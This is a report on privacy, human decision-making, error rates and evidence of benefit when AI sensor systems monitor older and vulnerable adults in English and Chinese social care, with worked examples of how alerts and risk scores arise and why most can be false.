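# Privacy and human control when AI monitors vulnerable adults in health and social care

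## What do these monitoring systems do, and who acts on their reports?

A monitoring system in health or social care has sensors around a person, software that analyses the readings, and a screen or message that shows a carer the result. The sensors may be in the person's own home, a care home or a hospital ward. Care services install them mostly for older people, many of whom have dementia, but also for adults with learning disabilities or brain injuries. Some people who receive the results want to know within minutes if someone has fallen, while others want to detect illness early or find out how much help a person needs.

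Adult social care is practical help with washing, dressing, eating, getting out and seeing people. In England, councils fund it locally and means-test it, whereas the National Health Service (NHS) is universal, national and free at the point of use, according to *‘No man’s land’* from the King's Fund, a health policy charity. The Local Government Association's *Introduction to adult social care* reports that about 19,000 organisations provide or organise the care, and that 84 per cent of the staff work for independent employers. One person's care can therefore involve a council that pays, a company that sends carers, a second company that supplies the sensors, and an NHS doctor who may see none of the data.

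English officials now say "adult at risk" instead of "vulnerable adult", as Thurrock Council's *Adults at risk* notes. Under section 42 of the *Care Act 2014*, a council must make enquiries when it has reasonable cause to suspect that an adult needs care and support, is experiencing or at risk of abuse or neglect, and cannot protect himself or herself because of those needs. This legal test is for stepping in against mistreatment, and many people with sensors at home would not meet it. In the everyday sense, which fits monitoring better, a vulnerable adult is someone who depends on other people's care because of age, disability or illness, perhaps only for a few weeks.

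### What each sensor records

The most common device is the motion sensor, which sends a signal when it detects a change in infrared radiation, such as when a warm body crosses a room. The software receives the time and location of the movement but not the person's identity. *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care* (2025), an evaluation of three English councils by the University of Oxford and RAND Europe's DECIDE centre, found that one council installed its systems mostly for people living alone because the software could not tell two residents apart.

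Contact sensors record when a door opens or closes. In *Lessons Learned From the Integration of Ambient Assisted Living Technologies*, researchers put them on the front door and the fridge in older people's flats. Smart plugs show when the kettle or the cooker draws current. 林 and 乐 (2026) report in *AI打开养老新世界*, for the business outlet Yicai, that the Chinese city of Guangzhou uses water and electricity meters instead of devices in the rooms. In one case, two hours of continuous water use set off an alert at the home of a 76-year-old who was staying with relatives. The family went to check and found a dripping tap.

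Bed sensors are pressure-sensitive mats under the mattress. They can tell whether a person is lying or sitting, and some also measure heart rate and breathing during sleep. Acoustic sensors pick up sound, which software sorts into types. In Medway, Kent, these include household activity, coughing, snoring and sounds of distress, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering, which hosted a discussion with the people who run the service there.

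Radar units send out radio waves and measure what bounces back. The waves pass through clothing, so a unit by the bed can pick up small movements that software uses to work out breathing and heart rate. *Privacy-Preserving Ambient Sensing for Activities of Daily Living* notes that radar also suits the detection of gait and falls, and that it works in the dark. Unlike a camera, radar takes no picture. Switching to an infrared camera does not solve the privacy problem, because people and their activities are identifiable in thermal images without further processing, as *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice* points out.

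Wearables, such as smart watches, measure the body most directly, provided the person keeps them on. *A Practical Case of Monitoring Older Adults Using mmWave Radar and UWB* contrasts them with motion sensors, door contacts and energy meters, which intrude less but give only indirect, coarse information about what someone is doing. Software has to fill that gap with inferences, which are conclusions about a person that no sensor recorded directly. If a fridge sensor records that the door stayed shut all day, for example, software might infer that the person has not eaten. Inferences can extend to feelings such as loneliness. For *Older Adults’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Passive Sensors to Measure Loneliness*, researchers asked 17 older people to accept seven kinds of sensor for six months, none of which records loneliness directly.

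### Five visits to the bathroom

An invented case shows how sensor readings lead to action. Mrs Ellis is 82 and lives alone. On an ordinary night, the motion sensor in her bathroom detects her at about 1.15 am and again shortly before 5 am, and records only those two times. After some weeks, the software has enough data to set a baseline, a record of what is usual for her. She usually makes two visits between 11 pm and 7 am, and occasionally three.

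The system logs five night-time bathroom visits on Tuesday and five again on Wednesday, compared with the usual two. The difference is large enough to trigger an alert, a message that something has happened or changed and that someone should check. By eight on Thursday morning, the alert is on a list at a monitoring centre: "Night-time bathroom visits: 5. Usual: 2."

The operator who reads the report has never met Mrs Ellis, but she knows that frequent trips to the bathroom can be an early sign of a urinary infection. Potter, Stockwell and colleagues (2025) use the same example in *Adoption and spread of home sensors for technology-enabled remote monitoring* to explain why services monitor patterns, since early treatment may keep the person out of hospital. But a new water tablet, an upset stomach, a late pot of tea or a niece staying over could also explain five visits in a night. So the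 operator rings Mrs Ellis, who says she is fine, only tired. The operator then rings the daughter, who comes round at lunchtime, finds her mother muddled and calls the doctor's surgery. A nurse tests a urine sample and the doctor prescribes an antibiotic. The daughter also puts a lamp in the hall, because her mother has been walking along it in the dark.

The software's role ended at eight o'clock on Thursday, and everything after that depended on people picking up the phone. If the daughter had been abroad, the alert might have gone unanswered. RAND's *Home sensor technology in social care reform* (2026) warns that sensors can do little for people who have nobody around to respond.

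The response was much faster in a real case from the Chinese city of Wuxi, which 林 and 乐 describe minute by minute. At 1.10 one February morning, a bedside radar unit reported that an older woman had left her bed. An operator responded within three seconds, saw on the screen that nobody was near the device, and rang her three times without an answer. At 1.15 the operator rang her family, who went to the house. At 1.26 they reported that she had slipped in the living room and had grazes, and at 1.29 the operator called an ambulance. Nineteen minutes from alert to ambulance call is quick for a fall at night, but a single case can't show how many such calls wake a household unnecessarily.

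### How much each message leaves to decide

The Wuxi message reported an event. Whoever receives such a message has little to interpret but must immediately find out whether it is true and get help to the person. The message about Mrs Ellis reported a change, and its recipient had to work out whether the change mattered, what had caused it, whom to tell and how soon. The councils in the DECIDE evaluation call the first kind "urgent alerts" and the second "actionable insights". Medway sends some alerts at once and puts trends into a morning summary. Rob Kennedy, of the council-owned company that runs the service, says that "AI surfaces it, and a human then decides what it means." After one immediate alert, prompted by sounds of distress late at night, a carer went to check and found a woman leaning out of bed for a television remote she had dropped.

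That description fits less well for a risk score, which is a number or category that estimates how likely a harm is. If the operator's screen had read "Urinary infection: high risk", the software would already have done the interpreting that she did by telephone, and the result would have left out the water tablet, the tea and the niece. She would only have had to decide whether to believe the rating.

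A predicted fall is harder to check than one that has happened. The Star's *In senior homes, AI technology is sensing falls before they happen* (2025), a reprinted New York Times story, describes a sensor in a Manhattan assisted-living home that tracks gait, posture and movement for patterns that may precede a fall. It also alerts staff when a resident does fall. Staff can confirm a fall by walking into the room, but they cannot confirm a prediction that way, and they still have to decide what to change in response. Other systems assess a person's current condition. The Department of Health and Social Care's guidance for English care providers, *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), describes software that calculates a pain score by combining an analysis of the person's facial muscle movements with a carer's observations. It is meant for people who are unable or reluctant to say that they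 are in pain.

A recommendation goes furthest because it specifies an action, such as "Book a doctor's appointment" or "Add a night visit to the care package" (the set of visits, services or funding that a person receives). The reader only has to agree or refuse. Refusing for a good reason takes more work than with the plain alert, because the recommendation leaves out the counts, the baseline and the other explanations, and the reader has to recover them first.

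### What services use the data for, and who watches it

Home sensors have three main uses in English social care. In assessment, a service installs them temporarily to see how someone manages, which helps when the person has memory or communication difficulties and a single interview would show little. In reablement, the short period of support that helps people regain independence after a hospital stay or similar event, services use the sensors to track recovery for perhaps six weeks. Long-term monitoring has no fixed end, and services use it to detect both urgent signs, such as no movement at all, and slow changes in eating, sleeping or use of the toilet.

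The meaning of a reading depends on why the person is being monitored. Five bathroom visits during an assessment may suggest that Mrs Ellis needs help at night. After an operation, they may help show whether she can manage with fewer visits from carers. In long-term monitoring, they prompt someone to consider infection.

Who reads the data varies just as much. *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care* gives the three councils invented names and describes these arrangements:

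| Council | Who receives urgent alerts | Who follows the patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Riverbourne | The council's delivery partner, which runs an alarm centre | A dedicated monitoring team at the same partner, which contacts relatives or other carers |
| Eastvale | The technology supplier | Family and friends |
| Steelgate, long-term monitoring | Nobody, through this system | The company that provides the home care, and the council's commissioning team |
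| Steelgate, after hospital | Nobody, through this system | The family and the supplier's team |

The Steelgate pilot ran without urgent alerts because the sensors could not connect to the council's existing emergency response platform. The council offered participants its separate emergency kit free during the pilot, but they could decline it. The sensors alone would not have brought anyone to help after a fall, though a family seeing them on their father's walls could easily assume they would.

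### Two trade-offs

The first trade-off is between safety and privacy. To spot Mrs Ellis's infection from her bathroom visits, a sensor has to record when she goes every night, including the hundreds of nights when nothing is wrong. Removing the sensor would restore her privacy but also remove the early warning. RAND also reports examples of sensors worsening anxiety and paranoia in people with diagnosed mental health conditions.

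The second trade-off is between early, consistent action and personal judgement. A good home carer notices a lot on entering a house, such as whether anyone has used the kitchen or the person looks rested, but most of this stays in the carer's memory and is lost when a different carer comes. Software counts the same things every night, whoever is on shift, and can flag a change before the next visit. But it lacks a relative's or carer's familiarity with the person. One woman in Steelgate told the evaluators that her mother had once gone out in the afternoon, which would look normal to any monitoring centre. The daughter knew this was highly unusual for her mother in the circumstances, and it turned out to need an emergency response.

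### How common the systems are

More than two million people in the UK use telecare, the general name for remote alarms and sensors in the home, according to a Department of Health and Social Care policy paper on the switch to digital phone lines. The most common example is a pendant or button that the person presses. Public Health Scotland estimates in *Technology enabled care* (2026) that 125,685 people in Scotland received alarms or telecare with council support in 2024/25, and that 86.9 per cent of them were 65 or older. Both figures include simple alarms as well as sensors, so they give only an upper limit on the number of people with pattern monitoring.

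In England, 43 per cent of the 1,085 care providers that replied used "monitoring equipment with sensors", according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings from the 2025 adult social care provider technology survey* (2026). This category covers fall prevention and acoustic equipment, whether or not software compares a person with a baseline. The share was 20 per cent among the smallest providers and 57 per cent among the largest. Of all respondents, 27 per cent used no care technology. Replying was voluntary, and the department warns against using the results to plan for the whole sector.

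Systems that do make that comparison are rarer. Potter and colleagues searched the English literature up to July 2024 and found no council that offered them as a standard service, and most projects they found involved 30 people or fewer. The DECIDE evaluation has since described larger projects, with around 100 active users at a time in Riverbourne and more than 600 in Eastvale, but it also concludes that this kind of monitoring has not become mainstream. In September 2026, the government's guidance still described many English care providers as in the early stages of exploring AI.

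## How does sensor data become a risk score, and how often is the score wrong?

The alert about Mrs Ellis, "Night-time bathroom visits: 5. Usual: 2", came from a calculation with several steps. Someone chose a rule for each step, and a different but equally sensible rule could have produced another number or no alert.

### From a signal to an alert

Much of the English evidence comes from Minder, a research platform that the UK Dementia Research Institute runs in the homes of people with dementia. Each movement record contains only a participant's ID, the time to the nearest second, and either the room where a motion sensor fired or a note that someone got into or out of bed. *Representation Learning of Daily Movement Data Using Text Encoders* (2024) describes 24.5 million such records from 134 people over a combined 65,962 days, or about 370 per person per day.

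Software has to infer bathroom visits from sensor firings, and researchers define a visit differently. Ugwu, Fritz and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups*, start a new visit only after five minutes without movement in the bathroom. *A Practical Case of Monitoring Older Adults Using mmWave Radar and UWB* counts every continuous presence of at least 30 seconds as a visit. Suppose Mrs Ellis leaves the bathroom, goes back three minutes later and spends a minute looking for her glasses. That is one visit under the five-minute rule but two under the 30-second rule. The definition of night also varies. Ugwu and colleagues use fixed hours, 9 pm to 7 am, while *A Practical Case* infers bedtime from when the bedroom light goes off.

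Next comes the baseline. Say that over recent weeks Mrs Ellis has averaged 2 visits a night, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard deviation measures how far her nights typically stray from that average. Dividing the change by it gives a z-score:

z = (observed − mean) / standard deviation = (5 − 2) / 0.8 = 3.75

Her five visits were 3.75 standard deviations above her average. For a restless sleeper with the same average but a standard deviation of 2, five visits would give a z-score of only 1.5. A personal baseline accounts for this difference in how unusual the same night is for each person.

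An alert goes out when the score passes a threshold. In *An Unsupervised Data-Driven Anomaly Detection Approach for Adverse Health Conditions*, Bijlani, Nilforooshan and Kouchaki (2022) tested thresholds of 1.65, 1.8, 3 and 4 on Minder data. They used a version of the z-score based on the median so that a few odd days would distort it less. With Mrs Ellis's simpler score, a threshold of 1.65 would trigger an alert at four visits and a threshold of 3 at five. A threshold of 4 would require six visits, more than she made, so nobody would have rung her.

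The 3.75 measures how unusual the night was for her, not what caused it or how likely she is to be ill. A new water tablet could produce the same figure as an infection. On a bell curve, a value that high would occur about once in 11,000 nights, but bathroom visits are small whole numbers that do not follow a bell curve, and upset stomachs, which also cause extra visits, are much more common than that.

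The length of the baseline also affects the score. Bijlani and colleagues got their best results by comparing each score with the previous 7 to 14 days. A short window adapts quickly when someone starts a new medicine or a carer starts coming at a different hour, but it can hide slow decline. If Mrs Ellis's visits crept up from two to four over three months, a two-week average would rise too, and the z-score might never get high.

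### Scores that come from past cases

The baseline method flags anything unusual, whereas a trained model estimates the chance of one specific event and needs past examples with known outcomes. *Digital remote monitoring for screening and early detection of urinary tract infections* (Capstick, Palermo and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model, built from Minder data. The examples came from 258 urine samples from 64 people, and clinicians diagnosed an infection based on 81 of the samples. The researchers assumed that each sample's result also applied to the three days before and after it, which gave them 1,752 labelled days, 534 of them with an infection.

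For each day, software calculated features such as night-time bathroom visits, breathing rate in bed, the time taken to reach the bathroom and the number of previous infections. The researchers compared six kinds of model, and the best performer was logistic regression, which is also one of the simplest:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a feature, each w is a weight that sets how much the feature counts, and b is a constant. The rest of the formula converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until days with an infection tend to score high and days without one score low. Capstick and colleagues labelled scores up to 30 per cent green, those from there up to 80 per cent amber, and anything higher red.

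Capstick and colleagues found that their model overestimated the risk of infection, probably because of the mix of days with and without infection in its training data. Fewer than 85 out of 100 people with a score of 85 per cent would therefore have an infection. The score can still rank days from less to more worrying.

A risk score does not have to involve sensors. The University of Leeds' *Using NHS data to predict patients’ risk of falling* describes the eFalls calculator, which uses information already in a person's GP records and raises the same questions about error as a sensor-based score.

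### Why most alerts can be false

Sensitivity, which machine learning papers call recall, is the share of people with the problem whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without the problem whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of alerts that are correct. A carer who has just received an alert needs to know the positive predictive value, which depends heavily on how rare the problem is.

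Take 1,000 monitored people, 10 of whom are deteriorating. This table compares two thresholds for the same invented system:

| | Lower threshold: 80% sensitivity, 90% specificity | Higher threshold: 50% sensitivity, 98% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating people flagged | 8 | 5 |
| Deteriorating people missed | 2 | 5 |
| False alerts | 99 | About 20 |
| Share of alerts that are right | About 7% | About 20% |

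The 99 false alerts come from 10 per cent of the 990 people who are fine. Because those people outnumber the deteriorating ones by 99 to 1, even a 10 per cent error rate produces far more false alerts than correct ones. If 100 of the 1,000 people were deteriorating instead of 10, the same software at the lower threshold would produce 80 true alerts and 90 false ones, so nearly half of its alerts would be correct.

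The lower threshold identifies three more people who are ill but produces about 79 more false alerts, or roughly 26 for each extra person found. Statistics cannot settle whether that trade-off is worthwhile, because the two kinds of error affect different people. A missed illness harms the person who is ill, while a false alert can wake someone who is well, make their daughter leave work to check on them, and add to the operator's workload.

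Bijlani and colleagues expect clinicians to prefer higher sensitivity because a false alert is considerably less serious than a missed illness. Capstick and colleagues set their risk bands with feedback from a clinical team, and propose that services could adjust them over time to match the care team's resources. This is practical, but a service short of staff could raise its threshold and increase the risk to the people it monitors, who would notice no difference in their homes.

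### Infection detection in real homes

In *Machine learning methods for detecting urinary tract infection*, Enshaeifar, Zoha and colleagues (2019) combined home sensor data with physiological readings from people with dementia. Capstick and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that study, judge its diagnostic performance insufficient and point out that participants had to take their own readings twice a day.

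Their own study monitored 117 people at home using motion sensors and a bed mat, which needed no effort from anyone. The model reached 65 per cent sensitivity and 71 per cent specificity on people whose data was not used in training. It therefore missed about a third of infected days and wrongly flagged nearly three in ten clear ones. Performance held up when the researchers used data from two and four days before the urine sample. This is the most encouraging result in the paper, because an alert that arrives with the test result is no use.

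The paper's headline figures are higher: 75 per cent sensitivity, 88 per cent specificity and 77 per cent precision. These cover only the days in the green and red bands. When the researchers ran the model on everyone's data for about two months, 69 per cent of days were amber. Infection was also more common in the test data than in ordinary life, with about one infected day for every three clear ones. If the same sensitivity and specificity held among 1,000 people of whom 10 had an infection, there would be about 7 true alerts and 120 false ones, so about 6 per cent of alerts would be right.

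Bijlani and colleagues tested the baseline method under more natural conditions, on 9,363 consecutive days from 15 Minder homes. Those days included 31 urinary infections and 10 hospital admissions, so 0.44 per cent of the days had a recorded event. The best version of the method found 84 per cent of the events, but 7.2 per cent of its alerts matched a recorded event. The average home had 32 alerts in 624 days, or roughly one every three weeks, and about two of them coincided with a recorded event.

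The researchers argue that the 7.2 per cent means little on its own, because many of the other alerts may have reflected real changes that nobody had recorded. That is fair, although a carer still has to follow up each one. There is at least as much reason to be cautious about the 84 per cent. An alert counted as correct if it came between ten days before the recorded date and seven days after. Random alerts at the same rate would fall within a window that wide about six times in ten. The researchers also tried many combinations of settings on these homes and reported the best results, which tends to make a method look more accurate than it is.

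A smaller American study shows how much the choice of test days can affect the results. Ugwu and colleagues recorded eight homes for a year each, or about 2,900 days. Nurses used weekly remote appointments to identify 56 days when a resident had a urinary infection. The researchers tested their software on those days and 61 nearby days without an infection, so nearly half the test days had an infection, compared with about 2 per cent of all recorded days. Precision was 74 per cent and recall 78 per cent. Each test run used only about a dozen days, and results varied widely between runs.

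One input to the model recorded whether a health event, such as an infection, had occurred in the previous three days. This makes the second and third days of an infection easier to spot than the first, when a warning would help most. Other systems could copy how this one handles uncertainty. It calculates a range around each prediction and outputs "I don't know" when the range crosses the threshold between "infection" and "no infection" without falling mostly on one side, which happened on 22 per cent of days.

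Nobody can yet give an error rate for detecting delirium, a sudden state of confusion that infections can bring on. *Passive Smart Home Monitoring for Delirium-Relevant Anomaly Detection* (Mou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran two algorithms on data from the same people in TIHM, a research project related to Minder, and set both to flag about 15 per cent of days. Together the algorithms flagged 126 days, but they agreed on only 29. The researchers had no confirmed diagnoses of delirium, so they could not tell which algorithm was more accurate, or whether either was accurate. Mou and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in method. A family would still get alerts on largely different days depending on which algorithm its supplier had picked.

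### Falls, and what "97% accuracy" means

According to NHS England's *Nationwide roll out of artificial intelligence tool that predicts falls and viruses* (2025), software from the home care company Cera predicts a patient's risk of falling "with 97% accuracy" and raises up to 5,000 high-risk alerts a day. The software uses information that carers, relatives and health staff enter in an app, such as blood pressure and temperature, and needs no sensors in the rooms.

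Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right, including the easy ones about people who were never going to fall. According to NHS England, around half of people aged 80 and over fall at least once a year, which suggests that perhaps 1 or 2 per cent fall in any given week. If 20 out of 1,000 clients fall in one week, software that never raised an alert would be right about the other 980, making it 98 per cent accurate. NHS England gives no sensitivity, specificity or positive predictive value for the Cera tool, and without them the 97 per cent figure is almost no guide to how well the tool finds the people who will fall.

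A conference abstract by Cera's own staff, *Developing and Applying Predictive Models to Identify Patients at Increased Risk* (Heger, Windle and colleagues, 2024), gives more informative figures. The model had 83 per cent accuracy and 61 per cent recall for falls in the next seven days, so it missed about four in ten falls. At those rates, among the same 1,000 clients, it would flag 12 of the 20 who fell and about 160 who did not. Again, about 7 per cent of the alerts would be right. The real share could be higher or lower, depending on how many clients fall and on the mix of cases in Cera's test data. The tool may also have improved between the abstract and the NHS announcement four months later, but neither document explains why their figures differ.

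Sensors may add information that records lack. *Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia Care* (2026), a research review, describes a fall prediction study of 54 older people with dementia. The model that used gait data from sensors in the surroundings had an area under the curve of 76 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the best model without that data. This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen person who falls gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who does not, so random guessing would achieve 50 per cent. The gain is large, but the study was small. The measure also doesn't depend on how high a score must be to trigger an alert, so it can't show how many false alerts a care service would have to deal with.

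Evidence on slower decline will take longer. *Development and Validation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Early Cognitive Decline* describes a Singapore study that uses home sensors to follow older people for six years. By June 2025, the study had enrolled 138 participants and had not begun its full analysis.

### Test rooms and real rooms

Some of the better-looking results come from laboratories rather than people's homes. *Privacy-Preserving Ambient Sensing for Activities of Daily Living* tested sensors on one volunteer in a laboratory set up like rooms in a home, using six furniture layouts. It measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. A low-resolution heat sensor scored about 0.78 at telling four postures and movements apart, and a cheap radar unit scored 0.61.

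The experiment had only one volunteer, so it cannot show how well the sensors would work for anyone else, and other work suggests that they would do worse. The 2026 review describes a radar system, trained on data from real homes, that recognised activities with 93 per cent accuracy for people whose data had helped to train it and 86 per cent for new people. Everyone is new to the system when it is first installed in their home. These figures also measure only how accurately the software recognises activities. If it mistakes sitting for lying down, every later step, from the baseline to the alert, relies on that error.

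### Where the errors come from

Most of the people who supplied labelled data to Capstick and colleagues lived with a partner, whose movements went into the same motion data. Adding the bed mat, which records one particular person, improved the results significantly. Bijlani and colleagues dropped their measures of time spent in hallways, lounges and kitchens because they could not tell patient from carer there. Mou and colleagues point out that a carer who comes every day distorts the data less, because the baseline already includes that movement. A change in the pattern of visits causes more trouble, for example when a son stays for a week or a carer is off sick.

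If a sensor's battery dies, software that treats missing data as inactivity may record that someone has stopped moving. *A Practical Case* avoids this by storing gaps in its location data as missing, but then there may be nothing to score. Of the 56 people in the TIHM data, only 13 had enough complete days for Mou and colleagues to use, and even for those 13, the researchers typically had to discard about a fifth of the possible comparisons. They filled smaller gaps with the person's median from the surrounding days, which allows the calculation to continue but makes a missing day look normal.

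People also change their routines without being ill. *Behavioral Markers in Older Adults During COVID-19 Confinement* reports that staying at home during the pandemic changed how older people moved around indoors, and that individuals responded differently. The same change can also have different medical causes. More bathroom use may point to an infection, but *Clinical Outcomes of Passive Sensors in Remote Monitoring* cites research in which people with mild cognitive impairment used the bathroom more than others did. According to *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care*, the evaluation of the English council schemes found that using sensors safely relied on knowing a person's existing routines well.

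The labels that researchers train and test against are themselves uncertain. Older people often have bacteria in their urine without being ill, and Bijlani and colleagues note that this is hard to tell apart from an infection that needs treatment. The date an infection started is also a guess. Capstick and colleagues applied each sample's result to seven days, so some of those days must have been labelled wrongly. An earlier algorithm had also prompted staff to collect some of the samples, so the test days lean towards people it had already flagged as possibly unwell.

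### Who gets the errors

An average can hide large differences between groups. Fan, Capstick and colleagues (2025), in *Urinary Tract Infection Detection in Digital Remote Monitoring*, trained a small neural network on Minder data up to the start of 2023 and tested it on the following year. It detected 80 per cent of infected days among men but 51 per cent among women. Its alerts were right 84 per cent of the time for men and 52 per cent for women. Moving the threshold for women cannot reduce both missed infections and false alerts, because a lower threshold would catch more infections but add false alerts.

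Fan and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by grouping people according to how hard their days were to predict and giving each group its own part of the network. This worked well during development but did no better than the original model on the later year's data, partly because new participants could be put in the wrong group. The researchers suspect that women's patterns in these data are more irregular. They did not examine age, length of dementia or whether the person had a carer, any of which might explain part of the difference. A shortage of women in the data is unlikely to be the whole reason, because women made up 27 of the 64 people with labelled samples in the earlier study.

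There is too little data to measure the gap for other groups. Of those 64 people, 60 were White, three were Asian and none were Black, so nobody can work out from that study how often the model would be wrong for a Black woman with dementia. Only 16 of the 64 lived alone, yet one of the English councils installs its sensors mostly for people who live alone.

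## Does monitoring improve care, or mainly reduce its cost?

The sensor in Mrs Ellis's bathroom records her every night. The usual justification is that she benefits, for example through earlier treatment or more time in her own home. Councils also hope to save money, which helps her only if they spend the savings on care. There is decent evidence that monitoring reassures families and brings help sooner after a fall. The evidence that it improves health is much weaker, and independent evaluators have confirmed almost nothing about savings.

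### What people in three English councils reported

*Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care* is based on interviews, held between August 2024 and April 2025, with 51 staff and other people involved in the services and 19 service users and family carers. Only three of those 19 were being monitored themselves. Many other monitored people lacked the mental capacity to consent to an interview, and the rules for this kind of study excluded them. Staff also chose which families to approach, which probably favoured those who were getting on well with the system. Most of the reported benefits are therefore based on the views of relatives and staff.

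The evaluators could not establish how far the findings from monitoring led to better health, but some of the accounts are persuasive. A daughter in Steelgate said that sensors had let her father, who refused all home care, keep living alone while his dementia rapidly worsened. A mother in Riverbourne took graphs of her son's disturbed nights to his specialist and got him investigated for sleep apnoea, in which breathing stops and starts during sleep. Staff said they found people sooner after a fall.

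Reassurance for families is easier to believe in, because families report it themselves. A son in Eastvale checks every night that his mother is in her bed or her chair. "I can breathe easy, until I look at the app again," he said. He once noticed that her front door had been open for three or four minutes. He rang her and learned that she had been looking to see who was passing. He told her not to do it, although he thought the real problem was that she was lonely. The app eased his worry, but it also led him to discourage a small pleasure of hers.

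Mental health services in particular reported that monitoring worsened some people's anxiety and paranoia. Some sensors look like cameras, which added to the feeling of being watched, and services had to remove equipment from some homes. RAND concludes that home sensors are not suitable for everyone, but gives no figure for how many people react this way.

Sensors are also little use to someone who has nobody to respond to them, and a person can lose that support after the sensors are installed. One practitioner in Eastvale feared that families would take on the monitoring and then find, perhaps within months, that they could not keep it up. If that happens, the sensors keep recording, so the person continues to give up privacy without getting help.

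### Why the evaluators could not work out the cost

The evaluators had planned a cost-consequence analysis, which lists a service's costs alongside each of its effects. They needed to know which sensors each person had, what that person's care cost, how often they went into hospital and their quality of life. No council could supply all of this, and none routinely recorded quality of life.

Eastvale came closest, with records on 6,399 people, 491 of whom had sensors. But the local NHS board controlled the health data, and the technology suppliers had not kept a full history of the devices in each home. Riverbourne supplied data on 226 sensor users and 226 similar people without sensors, but nothing on their health. Steelgate's records grouped home sensors with simpler devices such as fall detectors. The evaluators tried a survey there instead and received 18 replies, then 12 at the follow-up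 about three months later. Most respondents did not answer the questions about their use of health and care services.

The Eastvale figures show how easily a cost comparison could mislead. In the evaluators' main comparison, care packages averaged about £1,005 a week for people with sensors and £366 for people without. Matching the two groups on age, diagnosis, deprivation and other recorded characteristics narrowed the gap from £639 to £280. These were costs at the start of the care package, so they cannot reflect any effect of the sensors. Practitioners probably offered sensors to people with more complicated needs than the records showed. Anyone who later compared the two groups' costs without allowing for this would conclude that sensors make care more expensive.

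### An earlier system that its users gave up

In *New and emerging technology for adult social care*, Glasby, Litchfield and colleagues (2023) studied a system of home sensors with AI, which they gave the pseudonym IndependencePlus. They did the study for BRACE, an evaluation centre run by Birmingham and Cambridge universities and RAND. All five of the organisations they first approached had tried the system and stopped using it. The study covered two councils and a care home run by a charity, and none of the 20 interviews at these sites was with a person who received care.

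The sensors did not work continuously for long enough to establish anyone's routine reliably. Staff found the volume of data overwhelming, and one site asked wheelchair users to wear step counters. Glasby and colleagues found no evidence of the savings the sites had expected, although one site reported needing fewer hours of direct care. One family checked the data during the pilot but was unwilling to pay for the system afterwards.

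Some of this was due to one immature product, which the supplier also redesigned around health data partway through the pandemic. Staff in the later DECIDE evaluation thought their equipment was generally reliable, as long as someone replaced the batteries and the internet connection held. Unclear priorities have been a more lasting problem. People at the earlier sites wanted prevention, better assessments, independence, reassurance and savings, sometimes all at once, and had not settled which mattered most. A pilot with this many aims is likely to disappoint someone, but it is also easy to call a success, because at least one of the five will usually look better by the end.

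### What the randomised trials found

Two large English trials could estimate what would have happened without the technology, which interviews cannot do, though both tested older equipment. *Effect of telecare on use of health and social care services* (Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues, 2013) reports on the Whole Systems Demonstrator, which randomly allocated 238 GP practices in Cornwall, Kent and Newham to telecare or usual care. Of these, 217 supplied participants. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of assistive technology and telecare for independent living* (Howard, Gathercole and colleagues, 2021) reports on ATTILA, which allocated individuals with dementia in 11 council areas.

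| | Whole Systems Demonstrator | ATTILA |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,600 people with social care needs, mostly recruited in 2008–09 | 495 people with dementia or similar difficulties, recruited in 2013–16 |
| Technology | Pendant alarm plus about four other devices on average, such as bed sensors and fall detectors | Whatever devices an assessment recommended, such as reminders and safety sensors |
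| Comparison group | Usual care, which could include a pendant alarm | Pendant alarm, smoke detector and carbon monoxide detector at most |
| Main result | 46.8% went into hospital within a year, against 49.2% | Rate of moving into a care home 16% lower (plausible range: 37% lower to 12% higher) |
| Cost of care per person | Social care £77 lower over a year (£565 lower to £411 higher) | Health and social care £909 lower over two years (£5,336 lower to £3,345 higher) |

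None of the differences in the table was statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced them, but the technology may still have had an effect. In the Whole Systems Demonstrator, the data were compatible with a cut of up to 13 per cent in the share of people going into hospital. The trial also measured home care in weeks, not hours, so it could have missed a change from three visits a day to two.

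The economic results were worse. *Cost-effectiveness of telecare for people with social care needs* (Henderson, Knapp and colleagues, 2014) used data from 1,189 of the participants and calculated a cost of £297,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), equivalent to one year in full health. It gave telecare a 16 per cent chance of being cost-effective at a limit of £30,000 per QALY. According to the GP magazine Pulse, care cost £1,014 a year more for each person with telecare once the equipment was included. Dividing that by £297,000 gives a gain of about 0.003 QALYs, or little more than one extra day of full health per person. With cheaper equipment and support, the cost per QALY fell to £161,000, still far above the limit.

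In ATTILA, people with the full set of devices had 0.105 fewer QALYs over two years than the comparison group, based on their own ratings of their health. Their carers' ratings showed no such difference. Fewer people with the full technology moved into a care home because they could not manage daily tasks (14 against 29), but more moved because of safety concerns (12 against 4). Perhaps the devices revealed risks that families felt unable to accept, though with numbers this small the pattern could also be chance. Howard and colleagues also found that the devices installed often did not match what the assessments had called for, which they say is how English councils were providing the technology at the time.

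Neither trial tested software that learns a person's routine over weeks and flags a change, so neither shows whether Mrs Ellis's system works. Their results should still lower expectations. In 2008, the argument for telecare was that help would come sooner and people would stay at home longer. The argument for sensors now is much the same, and it was just as plausible then. Steventon and colleagues noted that services had invested without robust evidence on service use and costs. The DECIDE evaluation reviewed the English literature on the newer systems and found no quantitative data on long-term outcomes.

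### Care homes that report far fewer falls

The figures from care homes are much more impressive. A government announcement, *4D tech to prevent falls to be rolled out*, repeats claims from pilots of one system that falls dropped by 66 per cent and ambulance use after falls by about 97.5 per cent. It also announces £1 million for an NHS board in London to test the system further. ehospice's *Care Home Falls Cut by 87% Using AI Technology* has a higher figure in its headline, but the article applies it to "some homes".

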